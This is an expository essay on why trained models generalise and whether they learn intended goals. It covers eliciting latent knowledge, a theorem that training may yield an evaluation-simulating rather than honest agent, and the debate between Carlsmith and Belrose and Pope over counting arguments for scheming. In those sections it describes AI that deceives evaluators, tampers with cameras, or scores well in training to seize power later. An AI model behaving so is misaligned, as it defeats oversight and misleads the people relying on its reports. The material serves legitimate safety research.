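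Yudkowsky tells a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers collected 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

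He then counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to divide them into two groups. Without an inductive bias, a learner would need a label for every possible image. Suppose the training set consists of three smiles as positive examples, with frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. These labels fit both a concept that includes molecular smiley faces and one that excludes them. The machine's way of generalising determines which of the two it learns, though the correct one depends on what its makers want.

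Yudkowsky therefore thinks Hibbard's reply concerns the wrong ability. A machine may be able to tell a molecular smiley from a human face and still put both in the category it learned from the examples, just as a person classifying works of art might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling even though she is only paint.

Yudkowsky's other argument is about the labels. People decide what counts as a "smile" or as "alive" partly by considering what they want the concept for, and new cases can make them consider things that never mattered before. He gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off that support would be murder. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the considerations relevant to her case did not affect any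 of the labels, and even a learner with the best possible inductive bias could not recover them from those pictures.

The counting argument shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that the bias will be a bad one. We can't infer from the number of wrong concepts how likely a given procedure is to choose one. It is an empirical question which rules neural networks tend to learn. The argument about new considerations doesn't depend on counting. It is strongest for a learner that has only the labelled pictures, because a system also trained on a great deal of human writing may have encountered those considerations in it.

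### Asking about the cases in dispute

The guarantees for learning from a fixed source of examples do not apply to Yudkowsky's machine, which meets inputs unlike any in its training. The guarantees for online learning cover new kinds of input, but they allow an error at the worst possible moment. Active learning is meant to avoid both problems by letting the learner choose which inputs people label.

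The learner starts with a set $H$ of candidate rules. It looks for an input on which about half of them give one verdict and half the other, and asks a person for the correct answer. It then discards every rule that gave the wrong one. If each question halves the set, the number of questions needed to leave a single rule is

$$\log_2 |H| .$$

Suppose the engineers know that a weld is faulty exactly when it has a crack longer than some limit, and they have 1,024 candidate limits. The learner requests a label for a weld whose crack length is in the middle of the range, repeats this with whichever half remains, and finds the limit after ten labels. A million candidates would take 20. Randomly chosen welds would require far more labels, because most cracks are nowhere near the limit. If people sometimes make random labelling errors, the learner needs more labels but can still find the limit.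 It can't correct an error that people make consistently, because they would give the same wrong label again.

When $H$ contains the right rule and the answers are correct, the learner either finds that rule or is left with several candidates and can report the uncertainty, which is much better than a confident mistake. However, finding the rule in few questions depends on starting with a small set. If $H$ contains all $2^{1024}$ rules on ten features, each question still halves the set, but the formula gives 1,024 questions, one for every possible input.

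A small set can be just as difficult. Suppose $H$ contains one plain rule $h$ and, for each input $x'$, a rival that differs from it only there:

$$h_{x'}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - h(x) & \text{if } x = x', \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten features there are 1,025 rules, and no question comes close to halving that set. If the plain rule is right, each answer eliminates exactly one rival, so 524 rivals remain after 500 questions, even though the formula suggests that about ten questions are needed. The same happens if $H$ consists of all computer programs, because any program has variants that behave identically except on one input. The learner could prefer the plain rule because its description is shorter. This may well be sensible, but it is an inductive bias that the answers have not confirmed.

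The learner can also fail if $H$ lacks the right rule. The answers may contradict every candidate, in which case the engineers at least learn that their set was inadequate, or they may leave one wrong candidate. Suppose the factory wants to flag any crack longer than 5 mm and, on pressure vessels, any crack at all. If $H$ contains only rules about length, and the learner asks only about ordinary welds, it will settle on 5 mm. With one rule left, it has no disagreement to ask about, so it stops and reports no uncertainty.

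### Questions that the evaluator cannot answer

Active learning requires a person who can answer the learner's questions, but often nobody can check the answers to the most important ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, together with a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The model may contain the information that the cameras were tampered with, because it needed that information to predict what they would show. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the model to report such information.

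The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The organisers had already considered most of the approaches and grouped the proposals by the counterexamples to them.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised the problem and proved a limit on what feedback can achieve. Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers a question about the weather. Its developers reward answers they judge correct. They also want it to answer questions about sunshine, which nobody has measured.

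The researchers draw this situation as a causal influence diagram. Circles stand for facts about the world, a square for the agent's decision, and a diamond for the reward, or utility. An arrow into a circle or the diamond shows what influences it, and an arrow into the square shows what information the agent has when it decides. In the weather diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the three measurements and from the measurements to the answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the answer, because the agent doesn't observe sunshine, or from sunshine to the reward, because the developers don't observe it either.

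A variable is latent for someone who doesn't observe it directly. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the variable is latent for the people asking the questions, but the agent may observe it or may be better at inferring it.

The proof also needs definitions of an agent, of capability and of honesty:

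- **Agent.** A policy is a way of choosing answers from the available information. An agent is a map that gives a policy for every distribution shift, such as a move to a hotter country where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C.
- **Robustly capable agent.** Its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every shift. Suppose the wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the evaluators check answers against another station. A robustly capable agent will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.
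- **Honest answer.** It is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent has observed. In this framework, that is what the agent believes.
- **Truthful answer.** It is the value that is actually correct. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest decision that is not truthful.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the truth. This seems to imply that developers could train an honest agent by rewarding true answers.

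### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues first define goal misgeneralisation. Let $U$ be the objective that the developers reward and $\mathcal S$ the set of distributions used in training. An agent misgeneralises its goal on new distributions if it meets two conditions:

1. On every distribution in $\mathcal S$, its policy is optimal for $U$.
2. On the new distributions, its policies are optimal for some other objective $\tilde U$ and very poor for $U$.

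The second condition separates goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. A weather reporter that gives random answers in a hot country has lost its ability to answer, but one that skilfully gives the answers its evaluators would accept, even wrong ones, is using that ability for a different goal.

Training is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if both have the same optimal policies on every distribution in $\mathcal S$. The lemma concerns a training strategy that might return any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal S$. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and some $\tilde U$ that diverges from it substantially elsewhere, the strategy may return an agent that misgeneralises its goal. This is because an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere is also optimal for $U$ on the training distributions, so the strategy might return it. That agent performs very badly under $U$ on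 the distribution where the objectives diverge.

To apply the lemma to honesty, the researchers add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator forms a best guess $E$ about the true value $Y$ and rewards the agent when its answer $D$ equals $E$. The researchers compare this objective with one that rewards the answer most likely to be true given the agent's information. An agent that follows the objective of matching $E$ is an evaluation simulator.

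If the evaluator is right throughout training, the two objectives reward the same answers during training. They diverge on any distribution outside training where the evaluator makes mistakes, and the lemma then applies. By the theorem, a training strategy that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may return the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even when all the feedback was correct.

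Suppose that the evaluators assume the sun shone whenever a report is warm and dry, and that this assumption was correct for every training report. A later report comes from a region covered in smoke. It is warm and dry, but the temperatures are slightly too low for a sunny day, so the agent's model makes "no sun" more probable. An honest agent answers "no sun" and an evaluation simulator answers "sun", although nothing in their training records distinguishes the two agents.

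Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for feedback that contains errors. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, every agent that is optimal for that feedback is dishonest, because it gets more reward by repeating the mistakes. The factory gauge's systematic error on oily plates has the same effect. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. The theorem also requires some technical conditions on the diagram, including that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

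### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but not that it will, and it gives no probability. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result. Friedl and colleagues rule out a guarantee of honesty from a certain class of training strategies, but a strategy in that class might still produce an honest agent almost every time.

The theorem applies only to a training strategy that is "indifferent" between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may return either. This condition describes the developers' knowledge as much as the training procedure. Gradient descent might strongly favour either honest agents or evaluation simulators, and the theorem would still apply as long as nobody knew which. It would no longer apply if somebody showed that the procedure reliably produces honest agents. Like the counting argument,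 the theorem shows that the data permit an unwanted rule, but not how likely training is to find it.

The result also covers only strategies whose feedback depends on the agent's behaviour. It assumes agents with optimal policies, which no real system has. The setting is easier than real life in other respects, since the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables and every question is about the value of one of them. Friedl and colleagues expect further difficulties where a system's concepts don't match human ones, because it may then be unclear what would count as an honest answer. They also state that their results apply to systems that only answer questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and others have proposed as a safer alternative to agents.

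### Possible ways out

Friedl and colleagues offer no solution but mention several directions. One is to make latent variables observable, as Galle did for Neptune. The developers could install sunshine recorders at some weather stations, and the factory could cut open some of its welds. Each new measurement lets the evaluator judge more answers correctly, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

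Developers could also include training cases in which they know the truth but their usual evaluator would get it wrong. This step follows from the definition of ambiguity, though the paper does not develop it. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that judges whether computer code is correct, with labels from a human engineer. The developers could plant subtle bugs that the engineer would miss and reward the AI for finding them. An AI that simulated the engineer would then lose reward, but one that simulated the engineer together with a list of the planted bugs would not, so this method would rule out one rival rule and leave others.

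Developers could also use a strategy that is not indifferent. The paper's example is a procedure that keeps training until the agent reaches a set level of capability, so the developers never knowingly accept a less capable one. This illustrates the definition but doesn't help with honesty, since the honest agent and the evaluation simulator are equally capable on the training distributions. The developers would need a procedure that favours honest agents for some other reason.

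The researchers also suggest basing feedback on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. If developers could read an agent's beliefs from its internal workings, they could reward it for reporting those beliefs, and the feedback would no longer depend on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues caution that AI systems may not have beliefs that can be read this way. Researchers would also have to test the method on cases where they already knew what the system believed, and it might still fail on other cases.

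## Whether the generalisation of neural networks shows that intended goals are learned

Almost every possible rule that fits a training set fails on held-out examples, yet trained neural networks usually succeed on them. Some researchers take this success as evidence that networks will also learn the goals their makers intend.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, illustrate the puzzle with a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The training problems fix 992 answers, so the number of rules that fit them is

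$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

If training picked one of these rules at random, each unseen answer would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of rules that get more than half the unseen answers right is too small for standard software to compute. A calculation using logarithms puts it at roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. The network nevertheless generalised to new problems.

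### Bad networks close to good ones

A network might generalise simply because its formula cannot express the bad rules. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that rules this out, by a group that included the computer scientist Tom Goldstein. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, deliberately built networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else. To do so, they added a second term to the loss:

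$$L(\theta)=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}-\log p_\theta(x,y)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}-\log\big[1-p_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y$ for input $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the training set $D_t$. The second is computed on an extra set $D_p$ from the same source, and is small when the network gets those examples wrong. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. With enough parameters, gradient descent can bring both terms close to zero.

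The researchers used a toy problem called the swiss roll, in which two classes of points spiral around each other. They trained a network normally and saved its parameters after every tenth pass through the data. Starting from each saved set of parameters, they searched with the altered loss and always found bad networks nearby. These were almost perfect on the training points but scored below 53% on test points, where guessing gives 50% and the ordinary run ended at 98.5%. On photographs of house numbers, a bad network scored 28.2% and a normally trained one 97.1%, although both had the same design and starting parameters and classified every training picture correctly.

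The training labels here were correct, unlike those in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, but the bad networks still fit them. Ordinary training must therefore have a strong inductive bias towards networks that generalise. Having many parameters does not by itself produce this bias. Huang and colleagues also fitted a linear model with 298,369 parameters to the CIFAR10 pictures. It classified every training picture correctly but only 49% of the test pictures, while a neural network with 269,722 parameters reached 92% on the test set.

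### Simplicity, volume and the path of training

One account of the bias is that training tends to find simple functions because more parameter settings produce them. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post compares a network to a computer program that fills exactly one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Suppose a table of the training answers takes up half of it. The other 4 million bits can contain anything, so there are $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ such programs. A simple algorithm that solves the whole problem might need only one kilobyte, which leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so there are $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ programs that contain it. A program picked at random from those that give the right training answers would almost certainly use the simple algorithm.

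The volume account makes a similar argument with geometry. It treats each network as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A network that fits the training data is surrounded by a region of others that fit about as well, and a search is more likely to end in a large region than a small one. With so many dimensions, a slight difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. For a network with 269,722 parameters, a region 1% wider in every direction has $1.01^{269{,}722}$ times the volume, a number with more than a thousand digits. For the house numbers, Huang and colleagues estimated that the regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

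A third account attributes the bias to the path that gradient descent takes from its starting point. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarises several theoretical results on this. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small parameters under a squared loss, and towards boundaries far from the training examples under the logistic loss, which is common in classification. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of such results, still describes the theoretical understanding of generalisation as limited.

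If the path were the main cause of good generalisation, networks trained with a different search method should often generalise poorly. Huang and colleagues trained one network design on CIFAR10 with 13 methods, two of which did not follow the gradient, and all 13 generalised far better than the linear model. An even cruder method draws random parameters until a setting fits the training data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a 2022 study by Chiang and colleagues in which this method generalised about as well as gradient descent. That supports the volume account, but the tasks were very simple, because random guessing takes far too long on anything larger.

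### What recent measurements support

Scherlis and Belrose separate a strong form of the volume account from weaker ones. In the strong form, the chance that training ends at a particular network depends only on the network's loss and on how likely its parameters were before training. They think this is probably false for real networks. In a weaker form, volume determines which region training ends in but not where in that region it stops. In their measurements, networks that generalised badly occupied smaller regions, which fits this weaker form.

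They also criticise how Huang and colleagues measured volume, which was to step away from a network in random directions until the loss got too high. Random directions usually miss the few in which the region is very long, so the estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, use the same basic method and accept its flaws, but argue that it still ranks regions correctly because their volumes differ so much. The ranking barely changed when they used 50 directions instead of 500.

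Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with bad networks on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was usually enough to make the region noticeably smaller. They also compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data, which earlier studies had not done. A network trained on 60 digits scored about 67% on the test set, and one trained on all 60,000 scored about 98%. Both fit the 60 digits, but the region that fits them is much smaller around the better network, so training on 60 digits finds the worse one. As the training set grows, the worse network's region shrinks faster, and the better network becomes the easier of the two to find.

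Volume therefore helps to explain why training finds one network rather than another, but a large region doesn't guarantee a good rule. Fan and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic with remainders for ten times as long as it took to fit the examples. The regions shrank steadily while test accuracy rose sharply. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final networks had found a simple procedure in a small region. If so, simplicity and volume are different things. The evidence from 2025 suggests that volume is a large part of the explanation for small image classifiers. It does not settle how much the path of training contributes, or whether the same holds for language models.

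All these studies tested networks on examples from the same source as the training set, so they do not show whether the factory's model would flag cracks or oil.

### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers how a model could score well in training and still have the wrong goal. He uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a model must understand that it is in training, care about something beyond its current task, and conclude that a high score now will help it achieve that aim later.

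The counting argument compares how many goals would lead schemers and non-schemers to score well in training. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would have the same reason to score well now whatever that goal was. Most models that score well are therefore schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

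Carlsmith explains this strict version without endorsing it. He prefers what he calls the hazy version, which is that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, given the kind of AI development he assumes.

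Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument about overfitting. A network must implement a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one that overfits. This conclusion is false, as the addition example shows, so they reject the reasoning behind both arguments. They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any. Critics of the no-free-lunch theorem objected to its equal weights on similar grounds. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

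The principle gives different answers depending on how one describes the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, about a random chord of a circle and an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses it:

- It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle.
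- It is 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle.
- It is 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The probability of scheming can likewise depend on whether one counts goals, functions or parameter settings. Unlike Belrose and Pope, that post still treats a counting argument as some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the less the argument reflects how people train these systems.

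### Replies to the overfitting comparison

Carlsmith replied in the comments on the post that it was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before the evidence came in. He compared this to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian. Without knowing Bob's tastes, we should give Chinese food a high probability. Suppose we then learn that he spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about the afternoon, but that is hardly a reason to change our guess about dinner.

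The comparison seems to me to weaken the claim that counting arguments provide no evidence. But Bob's hobbies and dinners are separate matters, whereas overfitting and scheming would both result from the same training procedure. Carlsmith accepts that success on held-out data might reveal a preference in gradient descent that also makes scheming unlikely, but he asks what that preference would be. If it is for models that behave alike in training and testing, a schemer may qualify, since it pursues the same aim in both. If it is for simplicity, schemers might even have an advantage because their goals can be simpler, though he thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires matters more.

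Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted algorithms, meaning the different ways of computing a function, rather than functions. His example is learning from points on a straight line. A great many programs produce the line, since one can take the shortest and add any amount of irrelevant code, and including them all makes the count favour the line, as in the one-megabyte example. If one counted functions, memorising the points would wrongly seem more likely, because there is only one line but many ways to memorise. On this view, the false prediction of overfitting came from counting functions and doesn't discredit arguments that count algorithms.

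This is a sound criticism of the overfitting comparison, but it doesn't restore the argument for scheming. It is easy to see why there might be more schemers if we count goals, but the claim that there are more if we count algorithms or parameter settings is empirical and could easily be false, as Belrose pointed out in the discussion. Hubinger accepted that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to count effectively.

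Another commenter noted that people had to discover how to train networks without overfitting. A researcher who did not yet know those methods would have been right to expect overfitting, and people may now be in the same position with scheming. The random-label experiments weaken this point a little, because one of the networks did well on true labels even without the usual measures against overfitting. Still, researchers had developed that network's design over many years by keeping what scored well on held-out data, which they could do because a held-out score reveals overfitting immediately.

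### What held-out data can separate

A held-out score cannot reveal scheming in the same way. Suppose a memorising network has learned the 992 addition problems and guesses on all others. The chance that it gets 100 held-out problems right is about one in $10^{430}$, so a perfect score practically rules it out. Now compare a schemer with a model that has the intended goal, where both give the same answers on every input the test could contain. For any held-out score $s$,

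$$\frac{P(\text{schemer}\mid s)}{P(\text{intended}\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{intended})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{schemer})}{P(s\mid\text{intended})},$$

and the last fraction is 1. The score leaves the odds exactly where they were. Training does penalise a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward, as Carlsmith notes, but it does not penalise one that never affects the score.

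Past success might still inform the odds we assign before the test, by showing what kind of solution training favours. In the one-megabyte comparison, a program that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and outputs nonsense on all others has to recognise those 992 problems. A list of them takes about 18,000 bits, which leaves fewer bits free, so there are far fewer such programs than programs that simply add. But a program that judges steel welds correctly and does something else on titanium needs only a short test for the metal. The same bias in training that protects against failure on a random held-out sample therefore protects much less against failure on a recognisable kind of input that never appeared in training. The network that told stars from moons by their position is a real example of such a failure.

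Belrose and Pope also suggest reasons why the bias of networks might work against scheming in particular. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could succeed. Here they identify a bias and explain why a schemer would go against it, which is the kind of argument Carlsmith asked for. But they give the argument in two sentences and don't test it.

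For inputs unlike the training data, Belrose and Pope mainly cite a 2021 paper by John Miller and colleagues, which they describe as showing that training performance predicts test performance very well, even when the test set looks fairly different. A commenter pointed out that the paper's first figure compares two test accuracies, one on held-out examples from the original source and one on examples from a different source. The difference matters because training accuracy can be a very poor guide to test accuracy. The bad networks of Huang and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope cite in the same post, were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on the test. Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on one test distribution usually have higher accuracy on the other. This is encouraging about average performance, but two models with equal accuracy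 on both could still have different goals.

### Goals as patterns of behaviour

Belrose and Pope have a more basic objection to the comparison between schemers and intended models: it treats a goal as a separate thing inside the model. In their view, a goal is only a convenient description of how a system behaves. They discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's natural surroundings most small black dots are flies, so natural selection can't favour a frog that aims at flies over one that aims at black dots. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no inner goal precise enough for the question to have an answer. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

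If they are right, it makes little sense to count goals as though training picked one at random. Carlsmith disagrees, at least for capable agents. Someone who buys a ticket to New York does so because she wants to go there and has worked out that the flight will take her, so her goal helps explain what she does.

The practical difficulty is the same whoever is right. If somebody throws small black pellets in front of the frog, we can't tell from its record with flies whether it will snap at them. We can describe the two possibilities without mentioning goals, as patterns of behaviour that agree on flies and differ on pellets. Another commenter made the related point that gradient descent only selects for good behaviour in situations that occur in training, which may not be the ones a system meets later. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is a major open question which learned patterns will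 have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

Their own example of a harmless inner objective shows that a system can also fail badly without scheming. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. They argue that generating more plans would lead the program to odd ones that the classifier happens to give low scores, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and would not make it start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

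## Optimising against a fixed sample, compared with training a network

Engineers who try many designs or settings on a fixed sample and keep the best are doing the same kind of search as the hospital program. This kind of search is mathematically simpler than training a neural network, and only some of its lessons apply to training one.

### Why the best result on a sample is too good

Suppose the factory wants the welding current $x$ that gives the lowest average repair cost. The cost of a weld, $F(x,\xi)$, depends on the current and on conditions $\xi$ that the engineers don't control, such as the thickness of the plate. They would like to minimise $f(x)=\mathbb E[F(x,\xi)]$, but nobody knows how often each condition occurs. So they record the conditions of $N$ welds and minimise the average cost over those:

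$$\hat f_N(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F(x,\xi_i).$$

This method is called sample average approximation. *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025), a paper on choosing which products to offer, cites proofs that the lowest cost found and the choices that achieve it converge to the true optimal cost and choices as $N$ grows. *Optimal Allocations for Sample Average Approximation* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Pasupathy, 2018) gives the best convergence rate as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

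If the engineers pick a current before seeing the sample, its average cost on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its true cost. The lowest average among all the currents is not. Let $x^*$ be the truly best current. The minimum over all currents can't be higher than the figure for $x^*$, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_x \hat f_N(x)\Big]\le \mathbb E\big[\hat f_N(x^*)\big]=f(x^*)=\min_x f(x).$$

Suppose there are just two currents, both with a true cost of 10 euros per weld. Each sample average is either 9 or 11 euros with equal probability, independently of the other. The lower of the two averages is 9 euros in three cases out of four, so on average it is 9.50 euros.

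*Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) explains the optimism by the fact that the true problem requires a choice that copes with every possible condition, while a sample contains only some of them. A larger sample reduces the bias. Leaving out each weld in turn from a sample of $N+1$ gives $N+1$ smaller samples, and the full sample's average is the mean of their averages. The mean of the smaller samples' minima is no higher than the full sample's minimum, because each smaller sample can have its own best current, while the full sample must use one current for all. The expected minimum therefore never falls as the sample grows. The paper's numerical experiments suggest that the bias often shrinks slowly and can still be significant in large samples.

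In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect for scores where higher is better, and named it the optimizer's curse. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$, $V_i$ for an unbiased estimate of it, and $i^*$ for the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\big]\ge 0.$$

Anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect some disappointment, even though no single estimate is biased.

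### A hundred settings tested on 500 examples

Suppose the engineers try 100 settings of their training procedure, and each gives a model that is truly 80% accurate. They validate every model on 500 examples, and the models' errors are independent. The standard deviation of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 1.79\text{ percentage points.}$$

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best-scoring setting therefore scores about $80+2.51\times1.79\approx 84.5\%$, but only about 80% on fresh data. The reported score is too high by about 4.5 points, but choosing that setting does no harm because all the settings are equally good.

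If the true accuracies instead vary around 80% with a standard deviation of one point, the winner scores about 85.1% on average but has a true accuracy of about 81.2%. The most accurate of the hundred has a true accuracy of about 82.5%. The search appears to gain 5.1 points over a random pick but actually gains about 1.2.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation. Here the factor is the variance of the true accuracies divided by the variance of the scores, $1/(1+3.2)\approx0.24$, which reduces the winner's lead from 5.1 points to 1.2. This corrects the forecast, but the same candidate still wins because every score shrinks by the same factor. Choosing a better candidate requires more data. With 5,000 validation examples, the winner would score about 82.9% and have a true accuracy of about 82.2%.

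Models tested on the same examples rarely make independent errors. If three quarters of the variance in the scores comes from examples that are hard or easy for all the models, the winner among the hundred equal settings scores about 82.2% instead of 84.5%.

### Overtuning in recorded searches

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often real searches end with a worse choice than they had already made. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the step size of gradient descent. After trying $t$ settings, the search keeps the one with the lowest validation error so far, $\lambda_t^*$. Write $\text{test}(\lambda)$ for the true error of the model that setting $\lambda$ produces. Overtuning is

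$$\text{ot}_t=\text{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*),$$

the difference between the current choice and the best of all the choices the search has held. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement over the first setting:

$$\widetilde{\text{ot}}_t=\frac{\text{ot}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}.$$

If the true error starts at 20%, falls to 15% and ends at 16%, relative overtuning is $1/5=0.2$. If it ends at 21%, relative overtuning is $6/5=1.2$, and the engineers would have done better to keep the first setting. If a hundred settings are equally good, there is no overtuning, however inflated the winning score is.

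Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven collections of searches whose logs included both validation and test results. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs and relative overtuning below 0.1 in 70%. In about 10% of runs, relative overtuning was above 1, meaning the search ended up worse than it began.

Those shares leave out about 38.5% of all runs, in which no choice improved on the first setting's test result by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ratio is unstable or undefined. Some of those searches may have done harm, since a search can start at the best setting and move to a worse one. Relative overtuning can also make a tiny loss look severe when there was little to gain. The test results are estimates too, so taking the lowest of them introduces the optimizer's curse into the measurement, and part of the recorded overtuning may be noise.

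One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in over half their runs, and more than 15% of their runs lost all the gains from tuning. Because the collections differed so much, a single percentage is a poor forecast for any particular search.

Schneider and colleagues then examined one collection more closely, using 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by nearly half, and using five rounds of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split cut them by almost 40%. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off. Compared with random search, Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting, overtuned slightly more often but by less, and one of the two versions tested found settings that did better on test data.

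### New test sets for old benchmarks

Those searches lasted hundreds of trials. Researchers have tested models on the same public benchmarks for a decade, which ought to be a harsher case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built the new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures mentioned earlier, and another of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. They divided the change in error between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts, where $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions behind them:

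$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

Sampling could account for only about one point of the drop. Repeated use of the old test was also an unlikely cause, because the more accurate models lost less. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate pictures.

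*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new ImageNet pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old pictures' difficulty by asking about ten annotators per picture whether its label was right, then choosing new pictures with similar approval rates. But the new pictures came from a pool with more doubtful labels, so a high approval rate was more likely to be due to chance.

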